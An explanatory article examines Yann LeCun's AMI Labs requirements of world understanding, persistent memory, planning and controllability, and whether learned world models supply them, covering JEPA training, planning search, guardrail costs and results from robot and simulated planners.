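# Persistent memory, planning and controllability as requirements for future AI, and whether world models provide them

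## What are the four requirements, and where did they come from?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is a Paris company that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded in late 2025 to develop an alternative to the language models behind today's chatbots. AMI Labs lists on its website four properties it wants its systems to have: they should understand the real world, have persistent memory, be able to reason and plan, and be controllable and safe. Persistent memory means that a system keeps information and can use it again after a task or conversation has ended. The company plans to build all of this around one learned component, a world model, which lets a system predict the consequences of its actions before taking them.

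LeCun compiled the list of requirements gradually, over several years as chief AI scientist at Meta, before the company was founded.

### Language models, agents and world models

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that predicts text. LeCun explains how it works in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Engineers hide some of the words in a text and train the network to predict each one from only the words to its left. Given a prompt, the trained model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that some of the text it produces triggers actions, usually over many steps.

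A world model predicts how a situation will change. In the interview LeCun describes it as taking an estimate of the state of the world at time *t* and an action the system might take, and returning a prediction of the state at time *t*+1. If *x*ₜ is what the sensors deliver and Enc is the network that encodes it, then

*s*ₜ = Enc(*x*ₜ) and *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = M(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action and M is the world model. Feeding each prediction back into M together with the next action gives a forecast for a whole sequence of actions, and a planner can compare such forecasts.

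The *s* in these formulas is a latent state, a compact internal description of the situation that LeCun usually calls an abstract representation. It leaves out most of what a camera records. In LeCun's example of a camera panning around a room, a model may predict that more wall will come into view, and perhaps a lamp, but it cannot predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun says he and colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting the images themselves, and he calls the attempts "a complete failure". His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which the network learns to predict the latent state of a scene instead of its pixels. The latent state has to keep whatever matters for choosing an action, which can include things out of sight. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a one-year-old who knows that a ball still exists after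 it rolls behind the couch.

Other people use the term "world model" more loosely. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the rival startup World Labs, has called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). She says these models learn the regularities of physical space and of change over time, such as how a garden would look from a spot where nobody has filmed it. Tech Brew (2025) similarly defines a world model as a representation of the physical world that captures how objects relate and predicts how they will behave. LeCun's definition, unlike these two, includes an action, and in his lectures he expressly excludes world simulators, digital twins and video generators. The difference matters for the four requirements because a system cannot work out which of two actions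 would turn out better from a model that does not include actions.

### How the list grew

In the abstract of his June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, how they could learn to reason and plan, and how they could represent what they perceive and what they intend at several levels of abstraction. He does not ask about persistent memory or controllability there.

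The paper proposes a design with six modules, which *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes individually. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the resulting states. A cost module scores these predicted states. It has two parts: a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as hunger or the avoidance of pain, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

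Two of the later requirements already appear in a small way in colloquium slides from April 2022 (LeCun, 2022). LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as "immutable" there, and the later safety claim grew out of that idea of fixed objectives. The slides also include a memory that supplies the critic with training examples, which is far less demanding than remembering a patient or a factory for years.

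When LeCun (2023) presented the design at MIT in July 2023, his heading described systems "that can learn, reason, plan". Eight months later, at Harvard, he added "Yet is safe and controllable". The Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), also contain the list of requirements in nearly its present form. Under the title "Desiderata for AMI", LeCun asks for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have persistent memory in the form of large associative memories, plan actions to fulfil an objective, and are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that developers use to adjust an LLM's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, so LeCun was criticising the way LLM companies pursue safety. When he repeated the list later in the lecture, he added reasoning "like 'System 2' in humans", using psychologists' name for slow,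 deliberate thought.

The list of requirements includes persistent memory, but the only store in the Harvard diagram of the six modules is still the short-term memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the 2022 architecture has the same gap, because it can hold a fact only in the world model's weights, where changing it requires retraining, or in a buffer that loses it when cleared.

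LeCun gave Fridman a different set of four in the same month. He said the "essential characteristics" of intelligent beings are understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The list omits controllability, which makes sense given how LeCun supports the other requirements. He compares machines with humans and animals, and his favourite example is the house cat, which understands its surroundings, remembers them and plans its jumps, but is not controllable. Controllability is something people want from a machine, and it needs a separate argument because the comparison with animals doesn't support it.

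By the time LeCun spoke in Paris in February 2025, reasoning had become a separate requirement and the planning requirement included the words "possibly hierarchically". The linguistics blog Language Log reproduces the passage in its post *AMI not AGI?*, but prints "consistent memory" where LeCun's slides have "persistent". LeCun also said that his group at Meta disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" because they considered human intelligence itself quite specialised. They preferred "advanced machine intelligence", whose initials spell the French word for friend.

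The fullest version dates from 1 April 2026. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, now speaks for AMI Labs and makes the list longer and more ambitious:

- Understanding covers any environment or system, living things included, where the earlier lists spoke of the physical world.
- Persistent memory comes in four kinds. In the ordinary psychological sense of the words, factual memory holds general knowledge, working memory holds what the present task requires, episodic memory holds particular past events, and procedural memory holds skills.
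- Planning is hierarchical, without the "possibly". On a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the upper level settles on getting to the airport, and the lower level works out how to reach the street and find a taxi.
- Systems should manage new tasks "zero shot", that is, at the first attempt and without training for them.

Working memory is an odd fit for that group because it normally lasts only as long as the task and so isn't persistent. The demand for handling new tasks without training follows directly from LeCun's view of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no prior training. The Brown list still includes control and safety but drops the words "by design, not by fine-tuning."

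### The argument for understanding the real world

LeCun has changed his evidence for the requirements more than the requirements themselves. At Harvard in 2024, he said LLMs were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. At Brown two years later, he began by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet cannot clear the dinner table. By then, AI had overcome several of the failures that first supported the requirements. He now relies on physical tasks and speed of learning, and his standard example is the 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours.

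LeCun's comparison of the data an LLM and a child receive has also changed. In 2024 he estimated that an LLM trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres carrying ten bytes a second each would have delivered about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, roughly fifty times as much. In the 2026 version he puts the LLM's training data at 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's at 1.1 × 10¹⁴, about a fifth more. The gap has shrunk partly because training sets have grown and partly because LeCun now assumes one byte a second per fibre instead of ten.

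Even the larger ratio would not have settled much because, as Fridman objected in the interview, language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that most of what people know comes from observing and handling things, and that language captures it only roughly. He argued that intelligence therefore needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one might be enough. This argument concerns the kind of information text contains, not the amount, and it is stronger than the one from byte counts. It is also harder to test, since no one knows in advance how much of the physical world a model might reconstruct from descriptions of it.

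### AMI Labs

LeCun had been Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years when he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He is now AMI's executive chairman and is also a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). AMI was less than three months old in March 2026 when it raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, a startup's first formal round of investment. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives its valuation as $3.5 billion before the new money and lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers.

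According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, AMI's first saleable product is around five years away. The company's first partner is Nabla, a French firm whose software writes medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. AMI's website lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as intended fields. A wrong action can do physical harm in all of them, which helps to explain why safety is on the list of requirements.

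The company promises open publications and open-source software, and by autumn 2026 it had begun to release both. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes several papers from early October. One of them, H-JEPA, stacks several world models. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it, and with three levels the success rate on a simulated maze task rose from 18% to 73%. Its five authors, including LeCun, released the code and all listed AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by members of the team still had ties to former employers such as Meta. A second project, RoboJEPA, enlarged the predictor to 8 billion parameters and trained it across several types of robot, and the team reported that planning improved predictably with computing power. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports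 that at the end of October LeCun and Randall Balestriero, another H-JEPA author, posted a study in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

These papers are mainly relevant to understanding and planning. The H-JEPA result is the most direct evidence so far for one of the requirements because it isolates the contribution of hierarchy, but it comes from a simulated maze, which is much simpler than planning a trip to Paris.

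### How new the idea is

Others share LeCun's view that language models leave something out. Li has built a company on the same suspicion, and O'Brien describes Louis Castricato, a doctoral student at Brown who gave up eight years of work on language models to found a world-model startup called Overworld. After LeCun's Paris talk, Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether world models were a new idea. Russell called the proposal "as novel and ingenious as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics", saying that AI had used world models since the 1950s and that several of its subfields depend on them entirely.

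This history is correct, and LeCun agrees with it. At Brown he called world models an old idea in optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best sequence of inputs to a machine, and cited a 1962 procedure by Kelley and Bryson. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, what is new in LeCun's design is that the system learns its world model. This is useful for a setting like a kitchen, because nobody has written down the equations for one as an engineer can for a rocket.

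Russell also made a more fundamental point. He told Brodsky that researchers have known since the 1960s that planning with a single uniform model is hopeless. Planning a vacation that way would mean working out 800 million muscle activations in advance. People avoid this problem by using many models at many levels of abstraction. LeCun has also called for such a hierarchy since 2022, but he and Russell disagree about whether deep learning can supply it. Russell had seen nothing in current systems that resembled the long process by which humans formed the concepts of physics. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington took a middle position, saying that machines could realistically develop their own world models but that researchers did not yet know how.

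### What "follows from a world model" can mean

Suppose the learning succeeds and a system has a good world model. How many of the four requirements does it then meet? Public descriptions of AMI's plan are loose on this point. Smith (2025), writing in *Fortune* when the company was looking for its first investors, described world models as systems that "understand physics, maintain persistent memory" and plan, so that memory becomes part of what a world model is. In LeCun's own slides memory belongs to the whole system, and the world model is one component of it. Someone who says that a property follows from a world model may be making any of three claims:

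- The property needs a world model. A single system that has the property without a world model would refute this.
- A world model is enough for the property. A system with a good world model that still lacked the property would refute this.
- A world model is enough once certain named parts are added. To refute this, one would need a system that had the world model and every one of those parts and still lacked the property.

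The rules of chess amount to a perfect world model of the board, because they determine the position that follows any legal move. But they don't determine which move to play. A world model is therefore not enough to play chess, though it is enough when combined with a way to score positions and a procedure for searching through moves. Whether good play requires a world model is a separate question that depends on whether a player could find good moves without looking ahead.

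The claim that a world model with added parts has a given property can be trivially true, because one of the added parts may provide the property by itself. For example, a world model with a database attached has persistent memory, but the database would have it without the world model. The claim is worth making only if the world model contributes to the property, which we can test by removing the world model and checking whether the property disappears.

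LeCun makes more than one of these claims. He says that LLM agents cannot plan because they cannot imagine the effects of their actions, which implies that planning needs a world model. For safety, the system is supposed to be controllable because it has both a world model and fixed guardrail objectives, which penalise or forbid predicted states judged unsafe.

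## How would a planner built on a world model choose its actions?

LeCun's claims about planning and safety rest on the same procedure. The system predicts where various courses of action would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the course with the best score. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes this procedure and the six modules that perform it. LeCun called the paper a vision and said that other researchers had already formulated almost all of its ideas in some form. His contribution is largely the way he combines them.

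### The six modules

Every module in the design is differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. Because the modules feed into one another, the system can trace a bad score back through the predictions to the actions that caused it.

The perception module supplies the latent state that the world model predicts from. The world model also infers facts about the present that the sensors missed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears metal smashing nearby and knows there has been an accident without seeing the cars.

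The cost module assigns each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and compares to discomfort. Lower is better. The number is the sum of an intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable critic, TC:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*), where IC(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) and TC(*s*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*).

Each ICᵢ is a drive that engineers build in. In a robot, one term might rise as the battery runs down, another might rise when an outside force overloads a joint, and a third might fall when the robot stands upright. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding. Training cannot change any of these terms, because LeCun wants to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". One commenter on the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* objects that he overlooks how hard it is to specify human values.

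A robot far from its charger may not yet incur an intrinsic cost for "hunger", but the critic can learn that such states tend to lead to an empty battery. The critic is trained on the short-term memory, which stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost at each step. Training takes a stored state *s*_τ, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (IC(*s*_τ+δ) − TC(*s*_τ))². The planner can then account for distant consequences without running the world model all the way to them.

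The short-term memory also holds the system's current picture of its surroundings. LeCun proposes a separate entry for each object or place. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms need to change.

The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for instance by adjusting perception to pick out fruit in a forest or one item in a cluttered drawer. The configurator allows a single world model to serve many tasks, so what the system learns in one can help in another. Because the tasks share one model, the system can plan only one at a time.

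The configurator also sets the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ. Engineers fix what each drive measures, but the configurator determines how much it counts, and a drive with a weight close to zero has almost no influence. LeCun advises keeping adjustments to the intrinsic cost simple, because complex ones could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. He mentions in passing that these drives would include "safety guardrails". *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that he leaves the guardrail terms unspecified, and argues that people could change the agent's goals only through the configurator. The configurator is also the least developed module. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

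### From observation to action

In his 2023 slides for MIT, LeCun split the score into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he described as immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrails apply to the whole predicted sequence of states, because a plan can reach its goal and still hurt someone along the way.

Suppose a delivery cart has to reach a door at the end of a corridor. With these two kinds of objective, the loop from the 2022 paper runs as follows:

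1. Perception encodes the camera image as a latent state *s*₀, and memory supplies what the camera cannot see.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_T−1.
3. The world model M predicts the state after each action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = M(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.
4. The cost module applies the task objective to the final state and the guardrail objective to every predicted state, and adds up the results.
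5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds no further improvement.
6. The cart carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, from which the critic can later learn.

If G is the guardrail objective and *w* its weight, the actor is looking for the sequence that minimises

J(*a*₀, …, *a*_T−1) = Task(*s*_T) + *w* [G(*s*₁) + G(*s*₂) + … + G(*s*_T)].

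The weight *w* plays the same part here as the weights *u*ᵢ in the 2022 paper.

Training a neural network also minimises a number, but it does so by changing the network, whereas planning changes only the proposed actions. In principle, someone could therefore send the cart to a different door by changing the task objective, without retraining the network. This is why LeCun expects such systems to manage tasks at the first attempt.

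The full loop takes a lot of computation because the world model has to run many times before the cart moves. LeCun calls this loop Mode-2. His design also includes Mode-1, which needs less computation because a network called a policy goes directly from the state to an action, *a* = A(*s*). The system can train this policy on its own plans by finding good actions in Mode-2 and then adjusting the policy to reproduce them.

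A policy acts without using the world model or the cost. The guardrails therefore influence a Mode-1 action only through the plans the policy learned from, which it reproduces only approximately. The claim that every action in the objective-driven architecture minimises explicit objectives is true only of Mode-2. LeCun still allowed for policies in a June 2026 talk at ETH Zurich, where he said that getting up from a chair may need no planning and "could be just a policy".

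### Searching for a better plan

Step 5 is the hard part, and there are two main ways to do it. The first is gradient search. Suppose the door is 10 metres away, the cart makes two moves, and the task objective is the square of the remaining distance. The actor's first guess is two moves of 2 metres. The world model predicts that the cart will end up at 4 metres, which leaves 6 to go and makes the objective 36. The derivative of the objective with respect to each move is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the negative sign means that a longer move would lower the objective. If the actor adds a tenth of 12 to each move, making it 3.2 metres, the objective falls to about 13. A second round lengthens the moves to 3.92 metres and brings the objective below 5. When the world model is a large neural network, the computer calculates these derivatives by backpropagation, the algorithm engineers use to train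 networks.

Gradient search works well when small changes in the actions cause small changes in the cost. It works badly for choices between separate options, such as turning left or right at a fork, because no series of slight improvements leads from one to the other. It can also stop at a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better.

Sampling search doesn't need derivatives. The actor draws many action sequences at random, runs each one through the world model and keeps the few with the lowest total cost. It then draws new sequences that resemble those few, and repeats. This works even if the cost jumps abruptly, but it takes many more runs of the model than a search that uses derivatives. With ten possible actions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million sequences, and the search can try only a small share of them. When the actions are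 discrete, the planner can also use methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the most promising branches.

LeCun prefers gradient-based planning. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it wasteful to generate many candidates and select the best, and said refining one candidate step by step was much more efficient. But he has not committed the design to either method. In the 2022 paper, he allows any form of optimisation and concedes that finding good action sequences by gradient may be very difficult in practice. He hopes training can produce latent states in which discrete choices become smooth enough for gradients to work.

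### Replanning and uncertainty

Engineers have for decades used model predictive control, in which a planner carries out only the start of a plan and then plans again from a new observation. At MIT, LeCun described his multi-step loop as identical to it. His system learns both the world model and the critic, which is part of its cost function.

Replanning keeps small errors from building up. If the wheels slip and the cart covers 3 metres where the model predicted 4, the next plan starts from 3. Replanning cannot help with an irreversible mistake, such as driving into a glass door that the model predicted would be open.

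What happens next depends partly on things the system cannot predict, such as whether the car in front will turn left or right. LeCun represents these with an extra input to the world model, a latent variable *z*, so that *s*ₜ₊₁ = M(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ). Each value of *z* produces a different future for the same plan. If *z* can take *k* values at every step, there are *k*ᵗ possible futures after *t* steps, or more than a million for two values and 20 steps. The planner has to sample from these futures or discard the less promising ones. It can then choose the plan with the lowest average cost, add a penalty for plans whose cost varies widely, or prepare for the worst case.

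### Planning at several levels

The trip from New York to Paris shows why a planner needs more than one level. The traveller cannot plan every muscle movement in advance, because there are too many and some depend on things nobody can know yet, such as how long it will take to find a taxi.

The higher levels of LeCun's world model predict further ahead in less detail. In Meta AI's example of a cook making crêpes, an observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs long before they could predict the path of the cook's hands.

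The top level of the travel planner minimises the distance to Paris. Each step in its plan is a condition for the level below to satisfy, so "be at the airport" gives the next level the objective of minimising the distance to the airport. Each level sets objectives for the one below until an action is familiar enough for a policy to take over from planning. LeCun compares this to a servomechanism, a device that receives a target position and keeps reducing its distance from that position. In the version he presented at MIT, each level also has its own guardrail objectives.

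A planner that works strictly from the top down may choose an airport at the upper level before finding, at the lower level, that there is no way to get there. LeCun therefore thinks it would be better to optimise all the levels together.

Learning the levels is the bigger difficulty. Engineers have usually defined the intermediate steps by hand, but LeCun wants the system to discover them. In the 2022 paper he proposed H-JEPA, a stack of JEPAs, for this purpose, but he left open whether anyone could build one and train it from video. In his Zurich talk in June 2026, he still called hierarchical planning unsolved and recommended it as a PhD topic.

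### Reasoning as optimisation

LeCun considers reasoning the same kind of process as planning. Given a function F(*x*, *y*) that is close to zero when *y* is a good answer to question *x* and larger when it is not, the system reasons by searching for a *y* that makes F small. For an equation, F could be the difference between the two sides. For the cart, *x* is the corridor, *y* is a sequence of actions and F is the total cost J. In the 2022 paper, LeCun says he uses "reasoning" in this broad sense of satisfying constraints, and notes that many classical forms of reasoning in AI can be written as optimisation problems.

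A chatbot of this kind would search among latent representations of possible answers. LeCun told Fridman that the system would first find a good one, then pass it to a simple language model to put into words.

LeCun's main argument for this approach is that a search can continue for as long as a problem requires, while an LLM performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or impossible. He acknowledged in Zurich that an LLM can do more computation by writing out more tokens before it answers. He described this as tricking the model into reasoning, because he believes that people do most of their reasoning without language. Since the total amount of computation is then no longer fixed, his objection is about where the reasoning takes place and how efficient it is.

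Treating reasoning as a search also gives no guidance on how to find an answer. Almost any problem can be put in this form if there is a way to check the answers. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalled the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that Newell and Simon based on the same idea. According to LeCun and Manyika, its designers had not realised that the search is usually intractable. When a program looks for the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of cities. LeCun's approach will work only if the learned latent states make searches like this much easier. He leaves open whether it can cover every kind of human reasoning.

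### How the world model learns

LeCun would train the world model as a JEPA. Each training example has an observation *x*, such as a few frames of video, the action *a* that someone took, and a later observation *y*. One encoder turns *x* into a latent state *s*_x and another turns *y* into *s*_y. A predictor takes *s*_x, *a* and the latent variable *z*, and predicts *s*_y. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor together to reduce the prediction error D(*s*_y, Pred(*s*_x, *a*, *z*)), where D might be the squared distance. Nobody has to label the video, because the later frames provide the right answer. The encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict.

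This freedom creates a problem called representation collapse. If the encoders produce the same numbers for every input, the prediction error is zero but the model is useless. The error can also vanish if *z* contains so much information that the predictor copies the answer from it. One remedy is to train the system to give mismatched pairs of *x* and *y* a high error, but the number of pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the latent state. LeCun prefers methods that directly keep the latent states informative. One of them, VICReg, requires every component of the latent state to vary across the training examples and discourages the components from duplicating one another. A separate restriction limits how much information *z* can carry. LeCun's 2026 slides for Brown University add a newer method, SIGReg, which pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, and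 a different family called distillation, in which one branch of the network provides the targets for the other.

Information that the encoder leaves out affects safety as well as accuracy, because the guardrail objective is computed only from the latent state and cannot penalise a hazard missing from it. Training favours information that is easy to predict, so the encoder may leave out hazards that are rare or hard to predict. The 2022 paper describes a partial remedy, in which designers add outputs to the model and train them to predict quantities they know matter for the task, so that the latent state has to retain those quantities. This protects only against hazards the designers have thought of.

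### When the task and the guardrail conflict

Suppose someone is standing in the corridor and the cart is choosing between two plans. Plan A goes straight to the door and passes dangerously close to the person. Its task cost is 0 and its guardrail cost is 5, all of it from the moment the cart passes the person. Plan B stops short of the door, so its task cost is 2 and its guardrail cost is 0.

The planner could treat the guardrail as a soft penalty and add its cost to the task cost with weight *w*, as in the formula for J. Or it could impose a hard limit, reject every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a set value at any step, and choose the remaining plan with the lowest task cost. The table compares the two methods when the world model is right about plan A and when it wrongly predicts a guardrail cost of 0.1 for that plan.

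| Predicted guardrail cost of A | Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | A |
| 5 (correct) | Penalty, weight 1 | 5 | 2 | B |
| 5 (correct) | Hard limit of 0.5 | Excluded | 2 | B |
| 0.1 (wrong) | Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | A |
| 0.1 (wrong) | Penalty, weight 1 | 0.1 | 2 | A |
| 0.1 (wrong) | Hard limit of 0.5 | 0 | 2 | A |

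With a soft penalty, the planner trades safety against the value of the task. It switches from A to B when the weight rises above 0.4, but it would return to A if the task were valuable enough. The hard limit excludes A regardless of the weight or the task's value. However, it may exclude every available plan, so designers have to provide a fallback. Stopping would be reasonable for a cart in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway.

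LeCun has described guardrails both as hard limits and as soft penalties. The Brown slides say that the system accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails", which is how engineers usually express a hard limit. But diagrams in the same slides show guardrail costs next to a task cost, and the 2022 paper combines all costs in a weighted sum, which makes each a soft penalty. Only hard limits would force the system to obey its guardrails, and even then only for the consequences the system predicts.

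Neither method protects the person in the corridor if the prediction is wrong. A weight above 20 would make the planner choose B even when it predicts a guardrail cost of only 0.1 for A, but it would also make the planner reject useful plans to avoid trivial risks. Lowering the hard limit below 0.1 has the same disadvantage. Preparing for the worst case helps if at least one sampled future shows the cart hitting the person, but not if the model misses that possibility.

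The search makes such errors more dangerous. A planner that compares thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest total will tend to favour plans whose risks the model underestimates, a problem known as model exploitation. At MIT in 2023, LeCun's list of unsolved problems included planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans when the model is uncertain.

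## Does having a world model give a system the ability to plan?

A world model, like the rules of chess, can be used to choose actions only when combined with an objective and a search procedure. LeCun included both, along with an action proposal, when he drew a planning agent at Brown in April 2026. The claim worth testing is that a learned world model is enough for planning once a system has these parts.

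Most of the evidence comes from four planners. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) used a model called V-JEPA 2-AC to plan the movements of real robot arms. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trained a far smaller model for simulated tasks. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, a method that adds a second, coarser level of planning to existing models. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert et al., 2026) trained a policy together with the world model, so that the search can start from actions the policy suggests.

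All four planners take an image as the goal. They score each plan by the distance between its predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal image.

| System | Form of the goal | How far ahead it plans | What it has besides the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Image of the finished scene, plus two images of earlier stages for pick-and-place | One action of at most 13 cm | Sampling search, sub-goals from people |
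| LeWorldModel | Image of the finished scene | 25 time steps | Sampling search |
| HWM | Image of the finished scene | Up to 75 time steps in simulation | Sampling search at two levels, a second predictor, learned "macro-actions" |
| LeWAM | Image of the finished scene and the number of steps left | 25 to 100 time steps | Learned action proposals, gradient search |

A time step in these simulations lasts a twentieth or a tenth of a second, so even the longest plans cover only five to ten seconds.

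### The help V-JEPA 2-AC received

Assran and colleagues trained their system in two stages. First, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in hidden parts of each clip. This model could not yet predict the effect of an action. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and the arm's recorded movements. Only the second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model in LeCun's sense.

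The planner takes 16 seconds on one graphics card to choose a movement, using ten rounds of sampling search with 800 candidates in each. It replans after every movement.

The team tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each. The arm always reached the position in the goal image. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Predicting latent states made the search fast enough to be useful. When the team planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, each action took four minutes even with a tenth as many candidates, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place.

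In the pick-and-place trials, however, people had already done part of the planning by splitting the task into three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that a planner of the same design, given only the final image, failed in all 50 trials with the cup and all 50 with the box. A planner that looks one action ahead picks whichever movement makes the scene look most like the goal. But to move a cup, the gripper may first have to travel away from its final position, which makes the match worse. The same planner succeeded in 30% of trials at opening and closing drawers, because some drawers need only a straight push or pull.

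### One world model with different planners

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. Its main test is Push-T, a simulated task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Maes and colleagues took each goal image from 25 steps after the starting point in a recorded attempt and gave the system 50 steps to reach it. The planner compared 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and succeeded in 96% of trials.

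The team then kept the same world model of block pushing and changed only the search method. The system succeeded 84% of the time with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the size of its steps, 67% with RMSProp, a simpler method, and 26% with basic gradient descent. LeCun prefers gradient search in principle, but sampling did better here. The ranking may depend on the model, since with PLDM, an older world model, Adam scored 80% and sampling 78%.

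A model can also contain the information a planner needs without the planner using it well. In Two-Room, where a dot must get through a door, LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM, yet Maes and colleagues could read the dot's position equally accurately from both models' latent states. They suspected that the model's predictions or the planning procedure caused the weaker performance. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points to the planning procedure. The paper kept LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor unchanged, replaced the planner and added a component that reads information from the final predicted state. Success in Two-Room rose from 85% to 100%, and the average over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The paper did not test the two changes separately, so the gain could come from better search, better scoring or both.

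### Compounding errors

Because a planner builds each prediction on the one before, mistakes carry over. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After T predictions the total error is

e_T = ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If L is less than 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). This is the case for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which ends up in the same place wherever it starts. If L is 1, the errors add up. If L is 1.1, the total is about 6ε after 5 predictions, 98ε after 25 and 138,000ε after 100, so the forecast is useless long before the end. Errors can grow this way when a block is pushed near its corner, since a small difference in where the pusher touches it can change which way it turns.

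One way to limit growing prediction error is to make fewer predictions. LeWorldModel predicts five time steps at once, so a plan of 25 steps needs only five predictions. Another is to train the model on its own output. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC partly on two-step forecasts, in which the second prediction starts from the first. They still say that long plans are limited by growing error and by the exponential growth in the number of possible plans. A falling success rate could result from either problem or both.

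### Model exploitation

A planner that compares more plans is less likely to miss a good one, but its world model will tend to overrate the plan it picks by more. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all turn out equally well, and the world model's error in scoring each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below xσ, the probability that all 1,000 are below it is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals one half when x is about 3.2, so the chosen plan typically looks about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. The typical overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 3.8 with 10,000.

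Real plans differ in quality, so the search is still worth doing. If the true differences between plans are as large as the errors and both are normally distributed, about half of the top-scoring plan's apparent advantage is real.

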